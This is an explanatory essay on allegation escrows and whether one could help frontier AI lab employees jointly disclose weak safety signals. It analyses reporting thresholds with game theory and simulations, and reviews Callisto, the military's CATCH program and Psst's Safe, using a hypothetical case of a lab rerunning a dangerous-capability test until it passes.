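# Escrowed threshold disclosure of safety concerns inside frontier AI labs

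## Why employees stay silent and how an allegation escrow works

An allegation escrow holds reports in confidence and releases them only when enough matching reports have arrived. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes one for sexual harassment at universities, where victims often keep quiet until somebody else has accused the same person. A student lodges a complaint with an escrow agent, who passes it on only if at least one other student complains about the same professor. An escrow can also hold other kinds of allegations, and *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) considers people who accuse their own employer of corruption. An escrow might also suit employees of AI companies who have noticed something worrying about a model and do not want to be alone in reporting it.

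### What lab staff can see

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of existing capabilities. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and decide when to release them, mostly in private, so outsiders know little about a test beyond what the company chooses to publish. *AI Companies*, an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, argues that many risks will therefore be visible only to people with internal access. Some of those people are hired to find problems. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) points out that safety researchers, evaluators and red-teamers (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) routinely raise concerns.

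Even employees with access to information find it harder to see the whole of a potential harm, because tech companies increasingly wall off information between teams, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025).

In a hypothetical case, a lab has published a limit for scores on a test of whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon. If a model scores above the limit, the lab will not release it without further safeguards. The new model scores above the limit. Somebody keeps adjusting the test settings and rerunning the test until a score falls below the limit, and the company publishes only that score. Three people each see a trace of this. An engineer on the evaluations team finds five runs in the logs where she expected one. An operator on the computing team notices the same job running night after night with small changes.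 An editor who works on the public safety report remembers a higher number in an early draft.

Each trace has an innocent explanation, such as a software bug, a routine check or a typing error. Rerunning a broken test is good practice, but it is wrong to keep rerunning a test until it gives the desired result and then hide the earlier runs, because chance alone will eventually produce a pass. A model that fails a noisy test 80% of the time has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. But none of the three can see that this happened. Each of them holds a *weak safety signal*, an observation that suggests a safety problem but is too uncertain or partial for its holder to report alone.

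### Exposure and doubt

Ayres and Unkovic give two reasons why someone who would gladly back up a colleague's complaint might refuse to make the first one. The more obvious reason is exposure. A lone accuser is easier to punish and easier to disbelieve, since whoever judges the matter has one person's word against another's. Each further accuser makes it harder to dismiss them all as disgruntled. The extra risk that falls on whoever reports first, compared with those who follow, is the *first-mover disadvantage*. In the lab, the company can tell the engineer that she misread the logs, and it can probably work out who had access to them. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

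The other reason is doubt about whether anything wrong happened, which Ayres and Unkovic call "wrongdoing uncertainty". In their example, a student cannot decide whether a professor's lingering hug was inappropriate, but would feel quite differently after hearing that other students had objected to the same thing.

The three lab employees have a deeper doubt than the student, who knows what happened but is unsure how to judge it. The engineer does not know what happened, and no law against retaliation, however strong, would reduce her uncertainty. It would help her to hear about the recurring job and the vanished number, but the two people who could tell her have no idea that she is wondering.

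### The claimant's dilemma

That makes silence a coordination problem, for which the standard model in game theory is the stag hunt. Two hunters must each decide, without talking, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who suspects that the other will settle for a hare should do the same. Unlike players in the better-known prisoner's dilemma, neither hunter gains by letting the other down, so each will hunt the stag if confident that the other will too.

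Ayres and Unkovic call their version of the stag hunt the "claimant's dilemma". Filing a complaint together corresponds to hunting the stag, and keeping quiet corresponds to hunting the hare. They note that claimants are in some ways worse off than hunters, because a victim often cannot tell who the other victims are, or whether there are any.

The risk of reporting alone can strongly discourage an employee from speaking up. Suppose three employees share a concern, and each values reporting with enough others at *b*, reporting alone at −*c*, and silence at 0 whatever the others do. If *p* is the probability that enough others join her, an employee expects to gain from reporting only when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 90, she must be more than 90% sure that enough others will join her. Her colleagues face the same calculation, so all three may stay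 silent even though all three would prefer to speak together.

An escrow reduces *c*. A deposit (a report placed in escrow) is not passed on unless it finds a match, so the depositor never faces her employer alone. She still bears a smaller burden *k*, which includes the trouble of writing the deposit and the risk that it leaks. Depositing is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 1, she breaks even at a 10% chance of a match.

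The *p* still matters, however. Ayres and Unkovic concede that people may not bother to deposit an allegation unless they think others are using the system too, and that an escrow with a reputation for being empty will tend to stay empty. The escrow makes coordination much easier, but somebody still has to believe that colleagues will use it.

### The rerun test in escrow

Suppose the three employees have an escrow at hand with a *threshold* of three, meaning that release takes three matching deposits, counting one's own.

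In March the engineer deposits a written account of what she saw in the logs and when, along with her name. The escrow agent keeps all of it confidential. This already helps her, because a dated account written that week will be worth more later than her memory of it. The agent compares her deposit with those it already holds, finds nothing similar, and waits.

In April the operator deposits a note about the recurring job. The agent must now make a *match*, a finding that two deposits concern the same issue. In harassment cases this can be as simple as comparing the names of the accused. Here one deposit describes log entries and the other describes a computing schedule, so a person or program must recognise that both concern the same event. If the agent makes the match, the count reaches two, but the escrow still releases nothing.

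In June the editor deposits her recollection of the higher score. The agent matches it with the other two deposits, bringing the count to three. This triggers *release*, in which the agent sends all three deposits at the same time to a recipient chosen in advance, such as a regulator or a member of the company's board. Until then, the lab does not know that any deposit exists, and none of the three depositors knows about the others.

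If the editor decides that she misremembered and never submits a deposit, the engineer and the operator have *orphaned deposits*, which stay locked up because too few others match them. To reduce this drawback of the arrangement, Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor turn her deposit into an ordinary complaint under her own name at any time. She could not withdraw it, at least for the first year or two.

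### Not knowing who is first

When the operator deposits in April, he does not know about the engineer's deposit in March, so he cannot tell whether he is the first. Ayres and Unkovic regard this ignorance as the subtler merit of the escrow because it makes reports that arrive months apart effectively simultaneous for the people making them. Nobody has to decide to go first.

Before depositing, an employee can't tell whether anyone else has deposited, but afterwards she can learn something from whether a release follows. If the threshold is two and there is no release soon after her deposit, she can infer that she was first, while with a threshold of three she can infer only that she was first or second. This is one reason deposits can't be withdrawn. Otherwise people could make a deposit, see whether anything happened, and take it back.

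An escrow also guards against copycat reports, because depositors cannot see one another's allegations. Once an accusation is public, later accusers may borrow its details, deliberately or because the news has changed how they remember their own experience, so an investigator has to discount what they say. Depositors have no public accusation to borrow from, so if their accounts agree, the agreement counts as evidence.

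Independent corroboration is easy to underrate when each account is weak. Suppose an outsider starts with a 5% belief that the lab reran the test to get a pass, and each of the three traces is three times as likely if the lab did so as if it did not. One report raises the belief to about 14%, hardly enough to justify an accusation. Three independent reports raise it to about 59%. If the operator and the editor were only repeating the engineer's story, it would stay at about 14%.

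Whether allegations are independent depends on the staff as well as the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic include the proviso that the accusers have not colluded, but colleagues in one building can influence each other's accounts without colluding, just by talking over lunch about an unusual job on the cluster.

### Suspicion escrows and whistleblowing

Most of *Information Escrows* concerns people who know what someone did to them. In little more than a page near the end, the paper sketches a version for people who only suspect something, the *suspicion escrow*, which is the closest precedent for an escrow for weak safety signals. In the paper's example, friends of a married couple each suspect that one spouse is unfaithful but say nothing to the other spouse for fear of having misread the situation. With a suspicion escrow, each friend could deposit the suspicion with an agent, who would forward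 the deposits only if enough of them came in.

Ayres and Unkovic recognize that the threshold is hard to set for an escrow that reports suspicions to a spouse. They suggest asking each depositor how many other people probably know, and basing the threshold on the average answer. They would let depositors stay anonymous. They would forward reports only to a spouse who had asked to receive them, partly because some people prefer not to know and partly because a malicious group could wreck a marriage with invented suspicions. Malicious reports are also a danger at a lab, but the right to remain ignorant applies less well to a regulator or a board.

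Their case for whistleblowing escrows is also short and rests on the weakness of legal protection against retaliation. They cite the Los Angeles police practice of "freeway therapy", transferring officers who reported misconduct to posts far from home, and the quieter habit of passing over supposed troublemakers for promotion. They say an escrow would probably not end unofficial retribution but would make egregious patterns easier to prevent, identify and prove. One of their examples, which comes close to the weak signal, is doctors and patients who hesitate to report a bad reaction to a drug in case they were at fault themselves. One bad reaction proves very little about a drug, and they suggest the threshold for this use might be in the thousands. For harassment, a threshold of two was supported by the results of their rough simulation.

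They expect escrows to do the most good where truthful allegations go unreported and where more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. The rerun test is more likely than harassment to meet the second condition. A professor who harasses one student in private leaves one witness, so an escrow will never catch him unless he does it again, while a single act inside a company can leave evidence with several employees. The first condition is harder to judge, because nobody can count reports that were never made. Some insiders do come forward. AIWI has published summaries of 16 anonymous cases, dated March 2025 to February 2026, about safety risks and leadership at frontier AI companies. An escrow could do harm if it tempted people like these to deposit an allegation and wait instead of reporting it.

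### An escrow that lab staff can already use

Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by veterans of whistleblower support, opened one such system, the Safe, on 20 January 2025. TIME reported at the launch that tech and government insiders can leave information there and either talk to a lawyer at once or ask Psst's lawyers to do nothing unless another person reports similar concerns. If both people then consent, Psst puts them in touch. Co-founder Jennifer Gibson said the Safe was meant to address the "first mover problem" and named frontier AI labs as places the public needs to understand. Psst calls the Safe a form of "information escrow", meant particularly for concerns about AI. Its appeal to tech and AI workers addresses people who are "not 100% sure it's a big deal", a description that fits the engineer, the operator and the editor.

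Psst's Safe differs from Ayres and Unkovic's 2012 design in what happens after a match. The Safe's depositors talk with a lawyer and then choose whether to go further. Ayres and Unkovic considered giving depositors that choice but preferred automatic forwarding to the authorities, because people might otherwise make fake deposits to find out who else had complained. Psst's approach is useful for weak signals, since three people who each have part of the evidence may want to compare what they know before accusing anyone.

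The matching is still modest. At launch, users picked their employer and the subject of their concern from drop-down menus, and lawyers looked for overlaps. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes an automated prototype that a Harvard laboratory built with Psst in 2025, but in mid-2026 Psst was still advertising for an engineer to build the next generation of the Safe. Nobody seems to have built an escrow for frontier lab staff alone, or one whose reports a lab has agreed to receive.

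The Safe has had light use so far. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 submissions to a test version of the Safe. The matching had found at least one employee whose concerns fitted those of an anonymous colleague. Gibson could not give details, so it is unknown whether the pair worked at an AI lab. Most people who came to Psst wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

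## How many matching reports to require

In the rerun test, three employees had each seen a trace and the threshold was three, so the agent could release nothing unless all of them deposited. With a threshold of two, it would have released the engineer's and the operator's deposits in April, two months earlier, without the editor's. But each of them would have had one fellow reporter instead of two, and the recipient would have had less evidence.

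Ayres and Unkovic explored this trade-off with a simple simulation of harassment at a university. The results depend on guesses, but the same arithmetic applies to a lab.

### A simulated university

The simulation has three stages. In stage one, each professor harasses between zero and four students. In stage two, each victim either complains openly or stays silent, without knowing what the others are doing. In stage three, silent victims learn of any complaint against the same professor and can add their own. Ayres and Unkovic then run the simulation again with an escrow, so victims in stage two can also deposit a complaint with an escrow agent. If at least two victims of the same professor do so, the agent lodges a complaint for them.

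They assume that 1% of professors harass one student, 3% harass two, 3% harass three and 6% harass four. Without an escrow, each victim has a 10% chance of complaining openly in stage two, and a victim who stayed silent has a 20% chance of joining someone else's complaint in stage three. With an escrow, 5% of the victims who would have complained openly deposit a complaint instead, and so do 15% of those who would have stayed silent.

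On these assumptions, the escrow raises the chance that a harassing professor is investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. It helps most against professors with many victims and does slight harm when there is only one victim.

| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance of investigation with escrow | Share of deposits orphaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
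| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |
| Average | 27.3% | 31.2% | 74% |

In the row for two victims, the professor avoids an investigation without an escrow only if both stay silent, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. That leaves a 19% chance of an investigation. With the escrow, each victim complains openly with probability 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%, and deposits with probability 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 14%. The chance of at least one open complaint is then 1 − 0.905², or 18.1%, and the chance that both victims deposit is 0.14², or 2.0%, for a total of 20.1%. So the escrow lowers the chance of an open complaint by about 0.9 percentage points and adds 2.0 points through matches.

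The result reverses if 70% of victims, rather than 10%, would complain openly without an escrow. Adding one then lowers the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%, because few victims would otherwise stay silent, and some who would have complained openly use the escrow instead.

Ayres and Unkovic chose their inputs by informally asking professors and students what seemed plausible and using the typical answer. They call the model "admittedly crude". It includes no false complaints and assumes that the escrow deters no professor from harassing. It also favors the escrow by assuming that most harassers are repeat offenders. Twelve of every thirteen simulated harassers have more than one victim, and the average across all of them is about 3.1, compared with 2.3 in the labor arbitration cases that Ayres and Unkovic cite elsewhere. The 31.2% figure therefore illustrates how an escrow could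 help, but it is hardly a forecast for any real university.

### Why two did better than three

Even in the favorable case, about 74% of deposits are orphaned. With a threshold of three, the share rises to 97.1%, because a depositor then needs two other victims to deposit reports, which each is unlikely to do.

Raising the threshold to three matching reports also eliminates the benefit of the escrow. The chance of an investigation is then about 26.5%, lower than the 27.3% without an escrow. Some victims who would have complained openly still use the escrow instead, and it almost never releases their complaints.

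A higher threshold might attract more deposits, since each person would come forward alongside more others. Ayres and Unkovic calculated that to make up for the move from two to three, about 36% of otherwise silent victims would have to deposit, instead of 15%. They think so large an increase is unreasonable to expect. They still favored two after trying hundreds of other combinations of inputs, though they say that theory alone does not settle the number.

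The orphaning rates slightly overstate the problem. The 86% for two victims includes cases where the other victim complained openly, so the professor faces an investigation anyway, and the depositor may hear of it and come forward. More often, though, the other victim has stayed silent.

### Counting witnesses in a lab

The simulation concerns people who repeat an offense against different victims, but the rerun test is a single event that several people can partly see. The relevant number is therefore the size of the *witness pool*, the people in a position to notice a given problem.

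Suppose the pool has *n* people and each deposits with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least two deposit is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

where the subtracted terms are the chance that nobody deposits and the chance that exactly one person does. For a threshold of three, one also subtracts the chance of exactly two deposits, and so on upward. If *q* is 0.2, the chances of a release are as follows.

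| Witnesses | Threshold of two | Threshold of three | Threshold of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 10% | 0.8% | impossible |
| 5 | 26% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 62% | 32% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 79% | 37% |

The rerun test, which three people witnessed, had a 0.8% chance of being disclosed at a threshold of three and would have had a 10% chance at two. The choice between two and three matters much less for a problem that twenty people can see. The number of people at a lab who can see a typical problem is therefore at least as important as the threshold.

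The value of 0.2 is as much a guess as any value in the university simulation, and the Safe does not yet have enough data to replace it. Real deposits would also tend to cluster in time. A dispute over a model's release might prompt several people to deposit in the same week, while a rumor that the escrow leaks could deter everyone at once.

An ordinary reporting channel, where one report is enough, provides a baseline for the 26% figure. If each of five witnesses used such a channel with probability *d*, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − (1 − *d*)⁵, which reaches 26% when *d* is only about 5.9%. So with five witnesses and a threshold of two, the escrow has to make each witness more than three times as likely to report just to reveal the problem as often as the direct channel would. With two witnesses, it has to make each about ten times as likely to report, and with twenty,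 only about 1.6 times.

An escrow could plausibly make witnesses three times as willing to report where reporting alone is dangerous. In the earlier example of the claimant's dilemma, an employee needed a 90% chance that others would report too, and the escrow cut this to 10%. A tenfold increase in willingness is much less plausible. At a threshold of three reports, even five witnesses would need to be about seventeen times as willing.

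The strength of the evidence matters as well as frequency, because a release contains more evidence than one report. In the earlier example, the outsider's belief that the lab reran its test to get a pass rose to 14% after one report and 59% after three. After two, it would be 32%. Two reports would be too few if a release led straight to a public accusation, but 32% is ample reason for a regulator to ask the lab for its run logs. The threshold can therefore be lower if the recipient will start by asking questions.

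### How the threshold affects willingness to deposit

The table above uses the same *q* for every threshold, which can't be quite right. Some people will deposit a report only if the escrow guarantees that it will be disclosed alongside many others. Others won't deposit one if they doubt that enough colleagues will ever do the same.

In *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) use game theory to model employees deciding whether to report a manager. They examine a "holding tank", which Brandeis International Business School's *Why do some incidents of sexual misconduct go unreported?* describes as, in effect, an allegation escrow run by an ombudsman. They find that a holding tank can encourage reporting but may also discourage it "by raising the bar to access reports".

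The employee in the claimant's dilemma, who deposits only if she sees at least a 10% chance of a match, illustrates how that could happen. Suppose she is one of five witnesses and thinks each of the other four has a 20% chance of depositing. With a threshold of two, she has a 59% chance that at least one of them will deposit. With a threshold of three, her chance of a match is 18%, still above her 10% minimum. With a threshold of four, it drops to under 3%, so she doesn't deposit. If her colleagues reason the same way, nobody does.

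For the three witnesses to the rerun test, this already happens at a threshold of three. The engineer would need both the operator and the editor to deposit, and if she gives each an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 4%. It would have been rational for her not to deposit. At a threshold of two, she would have needed only one of them, and her chance of a match would have been 36%.

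People may stay silent even when many of them have witnessed the same problem. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and Hsiaw (2020) describe an "open secret", in which all the employees know they have had nearly the same bad experience with a manager, yet almost none of them report it; they don't know whether their colleagues will. Safety problems can be open secrets too. Ayres and Unkovic propose publishing the total numbers of deposits and releases for each sufficiently large employer, partly to show people that others are using the escrow.

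People in a larger pool can also more easily leave reporting to somebody else. Cheng and Hsiaw's online appendix (2020) extends the model to people who benefit when a manager is punished, even if they didn't report anything themselves. These people need a worse experience before they will report. An engineer who wants the rerun test exposed, and who knows that nineteen colleagues have seen the same logs, may well assume that two of them will report it. The 93% for twenty witnesses is therefore probably too high, at least if 0.2 is the right reporting probability for a small group.

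### Reports that would have come out anyway

Some depositors would have reported openly if the escrow had not existed. This *substitution* explains why the university escrow lowers the chance of an investigation from 10% to 9.5% for professors with only one victim, since a lone victim's deposit has the same effect as saying nothing.

An escrow can make disclosure less likely even if it makes many more people willing to report, because those who would have reported openly may use the escrow instead. Suppose each of five witnesses in a lab has a 10% chance of reporting openly, so the chance of at least one report is 41%. An escrow with a threshold of two then opens. Everyone who would have reported openly uses it instead, and enough previously silent colleagues join them to raise each witness's chance of depositing a report to 20%. Twice as many people are now willing to report, but the chance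 that any report is disclosed has fallen to 26%.

That is an extreme case, because everybody stops complaining openly. Ayres and Unkovic varied the rate of switching in 81 further runs of their simulation. When 10% of victims would complain openly, the escrow stops being useful once about 30% of them switch to it. When 20% would complain openly, it stops being useful once about 15% of them switch. When only 5% would, it remains useful even if nearly half of them switch.

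Escrow may also harm, less directly, people who don't switch to it. Once the authorities are used to receiving matched complaints, they may take a single complaint less seriously. Ayres and Unkovic worry about a "de facto two-bite rule" under which nobody faces punishment until a second accuser appears. They expect the effect to be limited, since lone accusers already meet with suspicion, but they urge authorities to guard against it. At a lab, a safety manager could easily start asking why the escrow has not released anything about a problem if it is real.

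The main remedy is to keep the direct route open and easy to find. Ayres and Unkovic suggest a single website where a victim can choose between an open complaint and a deposit. When the legal deadline for a claim approaches, they would have the escrow agent prompt depositors to consider converting their deposits into open complaints. They also mention that unmatched deposits could expire after some years, perhaps at that deadline. A depositor who knows the expiry date is less likely to keep assuming she has dealt with the matter, though expiry itself does not disclose the deposit.

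A warning about a safety test is most useful before the company releases the model, which is usually much earlier than any legal deadline. When the company announces a release date, an escrow could write to the engineer, remind her that her deposit has not yet led to a disclosure, and ask whether she now wants to report alone or talk to a lawyer. It would have to send the same kind of message to every unmatched depositor, so that the message didn't reveal how many others had reported the same concern.

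A second, broader threshold could also release deposits that would otherwise stay unmatched. In one version Ayres and Unkovic discuss, the agent releases a complaint about a mathematics professor if another deposit names the same professor, or if three other deposits concern the mathematics department within three years. A lab version might release four unmatched concerns, each about a different test run by the same evaluations team. Ayres and Unkovic tentatively decide against a second threshold because it complicates the agent's work and is hard to explain to depositors.

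Some unmatched deposits may be better left in escrow. Ayres and Unkovic expect victims of blatant harassment to keep complaining openly, while people with milder or more doubtful complaints use the escrow and wait for support. On this view, the escrow usefully separates the two groups. Much of this applies to a lab, where most strange log entries really are bugs, and an escrow that keeps reports of them from a regulator saves everyone time.

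But the argument works best when doubtful complaints concern minor matters, and in a lab they may not. An employee's evidence can be thin because she sees only a small part of a serious problem. For example, an engineer might notice that a test was run five times instead of once. This is a trivial irregularity in itself, but it could also be the only sign she would ever see of a hidden failure on a bioweapons test. The deposit alone doesn't show which it is. So holding back doubtful reports has a real benefit for weak safety signals, but it could also lead to the worst losses.

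### Depositors who choose their own threshold

An escrow can let each depositor set her own threshold. Arun and colleagues favor this. They agree that a low threshold suits many cases of sexual misconduct, but argue that one or two corroborators may be hardly better than none for someone accusing an employer. They suggest that a threshold of 50, or even 500 or 5,000, could be more appropriate.

Under their rule, the escrow releases a set of matching deposits only if the set is at least as large as every threshold in it. Suppose three people deposit with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The escrow releases nothing, because the person who chose 5 needs four others, and without her only two deposits remain, which is too few for the person who chose 3. If a fourth person then deposits with a threshold of 3, the escrow releases the three deposits with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3, and keeps the one with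 a threshold of 5. A quick way to apply the rule is to look for a number *m* such that at least *m* depositors have chosen *m* or less.

Ayres and Unkovic considered the same idea and were doubtful. In their example, successive depositors choose 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The third depositor asked for a total of two, but her deposit stays locked even though there are now three, because the other two depositors asked for more than three. Nothing is released until the fifth deposit arrives, when four are released together. Ayres and Unkovic think it would be hard to explain to users that the escrow could keep holding a deposit after its owner's chosen number had been reached. Based on their simulation, they also expect that chosen thresholds would lead to fewer investigations, even if they attracted more deposits.

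The rerun test shows how easily that could happen. If the engineer chooses 2, the operator 3 and the editor 4, the escrow releases nothing, even though all three have deposited reports. With a fixed threshold of 2 or 3, all three accounts would reach the recipient.

The very high thresholds make sense for corruption that a whole workforce can see. If each witness has a 20% chance of depositing, it takes 250 witnesses to produce 50 deposits on average, and few safety problems at a lab will have that many witnesses. High thresholds also make it safer to submit a probe, a fake deposit made to find out whether real ones exist, because the escrow is unlikely ever to reveal who made it. Arun and colleagues had to design their matching procedure around the risk of probes.

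Still, a cautious depositor does not block anyone else under this rule. If two people have chosen 2, their deposits are released whether or not a third has chosen 5. Admitting people who would deposit only with a high threshold therefore does no harm, and it may produce a match later. Offering high thresholds does do harm if people who would have accepted two choose five to be safe. That is a serious risk for the small witness pools in the table, so a lab escrow that offers a choice would do better to make two the default and three or four the maximum.

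## What allegation escrows have achieved in use

Ayres and Unkovic had to guess how many victims would use an escrow. Since then, escrows for sexual assault allegations have operated on American campuses and in the US military, and their operators have published some figures. Callisto, a nonprofit that Jess Ladd founded in 2011 as Sexual Health Innovations, runs the best-known one.

### Callisto on campus

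Callisto's first escrow, Callisto Campus, opened in 2015, with Pomona College and the University of San Francisco as founding partners. Colleges paid for the service and offered it to their students through a website. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, a student could write a time-stamped account of an assault and keep it private, send it to the college at once, or ask Callisto to notify the college only if another student named the same person. The last option was an allegation escrow with a threshold of two. Reports went to the college's Title IX office, which handles complaints under the federal law against sex discrimination in education.

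University of Iowa's *Callisto* (2017), a committee's assessment of whether to buy the service, describes how the matching worked. Names are not unique, so the software compared the address of the accused person's Facebook page. After a match, the college received the students' names and contact details and the identity of the person they accused, but not their written accounts. Users could withdraw or delete a deposit any time before a match, which Ayres and Unkovic would not have allowed.

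By 2017–18 the service covered twelve colleges and a theatre company. Use varied widely between campuses, with 35% of undergraduates visiting the site that year on one and only 1.5% on another. Students put 30.1% of their completed records into the matching escrow and sent 13.7% to the college. So there was demand for an escrow even though students could make an ordinary report on the same website.

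But only 15% of that year's deposits were matched, and only 10% of all deposits since 2015. So of every 100 completed records, about 30 went into escrow and four or five of those matched, while about 14 were reported to the college. Direct reports outnumbered matched deposits by about three to one, or about two to one if Callisto counted matched deposits as reports.

The figures for 2018–19 come from the New York Health Foundation, which funded some of Callisto's work. Students created 280 records, of which 87 "were submitted into a match (i.e., repeat perpetrators)". That could mean that 87 records entered the escrow or that 87 found a match. The first reading is much more likely, because 87 is 31% of 280, almost exactly the share that entered the escrow the year before. If 15% of the 87 matched, that would be about 13 records, naming perhaps six assailants. More than 30 cases went directly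 to Title IX coordinators.

### Fewer matches than in the simulation

In the simulated university, 74% of deposits went unmatched at a threshold of two. At Callisto, 85% went unmatched for the year and 90% since launch. Some of those deposits may have matched later, but the gap is still surprising, because Callisto's account of campus assault is more favorable to matching than anything in the simulation. Callisto says that repeat offenders commit 90% of college assaults and that each commits six on average, while the simulated harassers averaged about three victims.

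If Callisto's account is right, very few victims were depositing. Suppose nine in ten deposits name somebody with five other victims, and the tenth names somebody with none. For 10% to 15% of deposits to match, each of the other victims would need only a 2% to 4% chance of depositing. Even with two other victims instead of five, a 15% match rate would imply a chance of about 9%, below the 14% that Ayres and Unkovic had assumed.

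The 96% probably includes many victims who had never heard of the escrow, and it would include some who were at other colleges or not at college, so it does not measure how many considered the escrow and rejected it. The premise is also uncertain, because Callisto acknowledges that studies of serial offending are limited.

The US military runs a larger escrow, the CATCH a Serial Offender (CATCH) Program. It began in August 2019 for people who had made a Restricted Report, a confidential report of sexual assault that gives access to care without starting an investigation. They can anonymously submit what they know about the suspect to military investigators. According to the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*, investigators compare each entry with other entries and with open and closed police cases. If they find a match, a support worker asks the victim whether to go ahead with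 an investigation. A victim who declines hears no more about it.

CATCH had received 3,571 submissions and made 203 matches by the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *FY25 Annual Report*. Matches involved about 6% of submissions if the department counts each match as one submission paired with a police case, or about 11% if it counts each as two submissions.

| Escrow | Period | Share of deposits matched |
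|---|---|---|
| Simulated university | not applicable | 26% |
| Callisto Campus | 2017–18 | 15% |
| Callisto Campus | 2015–18 | 10% |
| Callisto Vault, the later version | two-year pilot | 15% |
| CATCH | 2019–25 | 6% to 11% |

The military figures suggest that an escrow works better as it fills up. Yancy (2020), writing for a veterans' organization, gave the first count as five matches from 239 reports, or about one match for every 48 reports. In the 2025 fiscal year there were 48 matches from 572 submissions, or about one for every 12. A new submission can now be matched against six years of earlier ones, and the department keeps each entry for ten years.

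The department put the system's cost at about $1.05 million a year, nearly all of it for running the system rather than handling individual entries. It had planned for 1,765 entries a year, about three times as many as it received in 2025. At that annual cost, each match in 2025 cost a little over $20,000. Whether that is good value depends on what the matches led to.

### The sixfold claim

Callisto's most quoted result is that survivors who visited its campus website were six times as likely to report their assault to the college or the police as survivors who did not. An effect that large would easily be enough for an escrow with five witnesses and a threshold of two to outperform a direct channel.

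But the comparison is between people who chose to visit a website about reporting sexual assault and people who did not. Someone who has already decided to report has a reason to visit the site. In the survey that the New York Health Foundation describes, 43.6% of respondents had used the site's information about reporting options and 36.3% had looked for their college's policies.

Self-selection alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose that of 1,000 survivors, 100 will report and 900 won't, whether or not they visit the website. If 40 of the first group and 60 of the second visit it, 40% of visitors will report, compared with 60 of the 900 non-visitors, or 6.7%. Visitors would then be six times as likely to report.

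Callisto published the figure without a sample size or a description of the method. In 2017, the University of Iowa committee noted an earlier version, which said visitors were five times more likely "to have reported". Under that wording, some may have reported before visiting the site. The figure also does not isolate the effect of the escrow, since visitors could read about their options, write a private record or send a report straight to the college.

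Later accounts state the claim more strongly. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* applies it to survivors who "used" the service, a smaller group than those who visited the site. In a sympathetic article for the *Journal of Organization Design*, Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) also apply it to users and date it to 2015, although the source they cite is from 2018.

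Callisto also reported that at colleges with several years of data, reports per student had risen thirteenfold. These were reports through Callisto, so the rise could include students who would otherwise have gone to the Title IX office in person. Peggy Fitch, the coordinator at Central College, said many students there were more comfortable reporting online than walking into the office. That benefits those students, but it does not show that more assaults came to light. The period also included the start of the #MeToo movement in late 2017, which may have increased reporting with or without an escrow.

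Nobody seems to have published a controlled evaluation of an allegation escrow. A fair test of the service would have introduced it at some randomly chosen colleges before the others and counted reports by every route at all of them. An experiment with factory workers in Bangladesh comes closest, but it tested a way of protecting a single reporter.

### Why Callisto left the colleges

Selling the service was slow. Callisto planned to start in New York State with Canisius College, Binghamton and Cornell, but contract delays at all three led it to begin with two other institutions, according to the New York Health Foundation. Key staff left during the grant, causing more delay. Some universities had left the decision to the Title IX office alone, which created tension and meant the service was used less effectively. Some administrators also saw little value in matching because they were worried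 about assailants from outside the college.

Other universities turned Callisto down. The University of Iowa committee did not expect enough benefit to justify a cost of more than $40,000, and noted that the money could pay for another staff member, at least part-time. It found the tool's effectiveness hard to judge from the company's data alone. Some members objected to matching because it made survivors responsible for protecting everyone else. They also objected that Callisto told users about a match through their college e-mail address, which at Iowa lapsed two years after a student left. A first-year student who transferred after an assault could be unreachable by the time the assailant's next victim made a deposit.

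The University of Wisconsin–Madison refused the service even though a donor had offered to pay for it. According to The Daily Cardinal's *Administration rejects proposal to implement sexual assault reporting software*, the dean of students objected that it covered only sexual assault, was designed mainly for undergraduates, and was of little use to victims who could not find their attacker on Facebook. A student committee disputed all three points. The university adopted a different reporting tool.

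In an interview for Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*, Callisto's chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, agreed that Title IX offices had no budget for new technology, but also thought the offices did not want to identify serial offenders, who bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The interviewer, Jim Fruchterman, a former chair of Callisto's board, recalled that some offices had signed up but never promoted the service.

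Neither is neutral, and the objections from Iowa and Wisconsin were reasonable. But a college that adopts an escrow and then neglects it can make it fail, which may partly explain the range from 1.5% to 35%. An AI company would have similar reasons to neglect an escrow. If it hosted the service itself, few deposits could mean that staff had no concerns, that they did not trust the company, or that nobody had told them the escrow existed.

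DeTomasi said another reason for leaving was that survivors wanted to know about a match before anything went to the Title IX office. Callisto Campus used the automatic release design that Ayres and Unkovic preferred, but the prospect of dealing with the office was still a barrier for some users.

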